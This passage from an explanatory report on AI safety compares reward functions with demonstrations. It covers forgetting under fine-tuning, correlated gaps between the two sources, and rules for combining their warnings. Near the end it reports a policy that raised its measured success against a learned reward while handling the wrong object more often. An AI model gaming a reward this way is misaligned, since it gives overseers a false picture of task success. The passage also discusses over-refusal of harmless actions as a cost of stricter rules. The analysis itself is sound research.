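Their explanation is that forgetting depends on how far training moves the model from its original behaviour on the new task, measured by KL divergence. They studied this in a small network that had to indicate whether a handwritten digit was even or odd by answering with any digit of the same parity. Suppose that for a picture of a 4, the original network answers "4" 40% of the time and "8" 5% of the time. Reinforcement learning strengthens the correct answers that the network already gives, so "4" remains the most common. Training on demonstrations that label such pictures "8" changes the network's behaviour much more for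 the same accuracy.

In this small network, KL divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, whichever method had caused it, compared with 71% in the language models. Shenfeld and colleagues also worked out which correct labels would change the network's outputs least, and fine-tuning on these caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. Models therefore forget less when training keeps them close to the original model, which reinforcement learning tends to do and well-chosen demonstrations can also do.

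For a mixed specification, this is a reason to prefer demonstrations that resemble what the model would already do, and to keep the cloning phase short. It is weaker evidence about safety in new settings, because none of the tests measured whether a model that forgets less also avoids more of the hazards its specification omits. The tests covered general knowledge, instruction following, programming and, for the robot, opening and closing drawers.

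### Mistakes that overlap

Two sources protect against each other's omissions only if they omit different things. Suppose the reward function and the demonstrations each miss 20% of hazards. If *c* is the correlation between their misses, the probability that both miss the same hazard is

0.2² + c × 0.2 × 0.8

If the reward function and the demonstrations each miss 20% of errors, both miss 4% of errors if the misses are independent and 12% if the misses have a correlation of 0.5. If the misses coincide, both miss 20%, so the second source adds no protection.

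A hazard that one source covers can still cause harm if the method of combining the sources gives that source too little weight. The reward function may score a dangerous action badly, or the demonstrations may consistently avoid it. The agent may stop when either of these is true, or only when both are.

| Correlation between misses | Hazards missed if one warning is enough | Hazards missed if both are needed |
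|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 36% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 28% |
| 1 | 20% | 20% |

If the sources are independent and the agent uses the wrong rule, it misses 36% of hazards, almost twice as many as with either source alone. The safer rule, however, makes the agent refuse more harmless actions. If each source independently gives a false warning for 10% of harmless actions, the agent will refuse 19% of them.

Of the methods described earlier, multiplying a success reward by a resemblance score comes closest to letting a warning from either source rule out a behaviour. Minimising the largest regret can make the system cautious even where neither source gives a warning. Adding the scores, or fading out the imitation term, can let the reward override a warning from the demonstrations. In the Waymo experiment, the recorded drivers kept to their lanes, which was a warning against leaving them, but the reward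 for keeping clear of other vehicles may sometimes have outweighed it.

None of these studies measured the correlation between what the reward function omits and what the demonstrations omit, and there are reasons to expect it to be high. The parcel robot's designer and demonstrator both had only the training hall in mind. Often one person does both jobs, or the designer writes the reward function after watching the demonstrations.

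In robotics, the reward function may itself be learned from demonstrations. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) surveys 114 methods for scoring robot behaviour with large pretrained models. Some of these methods learn from the order of frames in successful demonstrations, assuming that later frames show more progress. This is usually true of the demonstrations, but a score that only rises with time would fit them equally well. When Liang and colleagues tested 27 scoring systems on videos of real robots, the scores given during an attempt tracked how much of the attempt had elapsed more closely than whether the task's conditions were met.

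Such a score can have the same gaps as the demonstrations. If every demonstration ends with the right object in the right place, neither the clone nor the learned reward has been trained on examples of a wrong object. Liang and colleagues cite an experiment in which training a policy against a fixed learned reward raised its success rate but also increased the number of times it handled the wrong object. Some newer scoring systems also learn from failed attempts, which provide information that successful demonstrations lack. For the parcel robot, the equivalent would be recording some deliveries in other buildings, or asking someone who has never seen the training hall to list what could go wrong.
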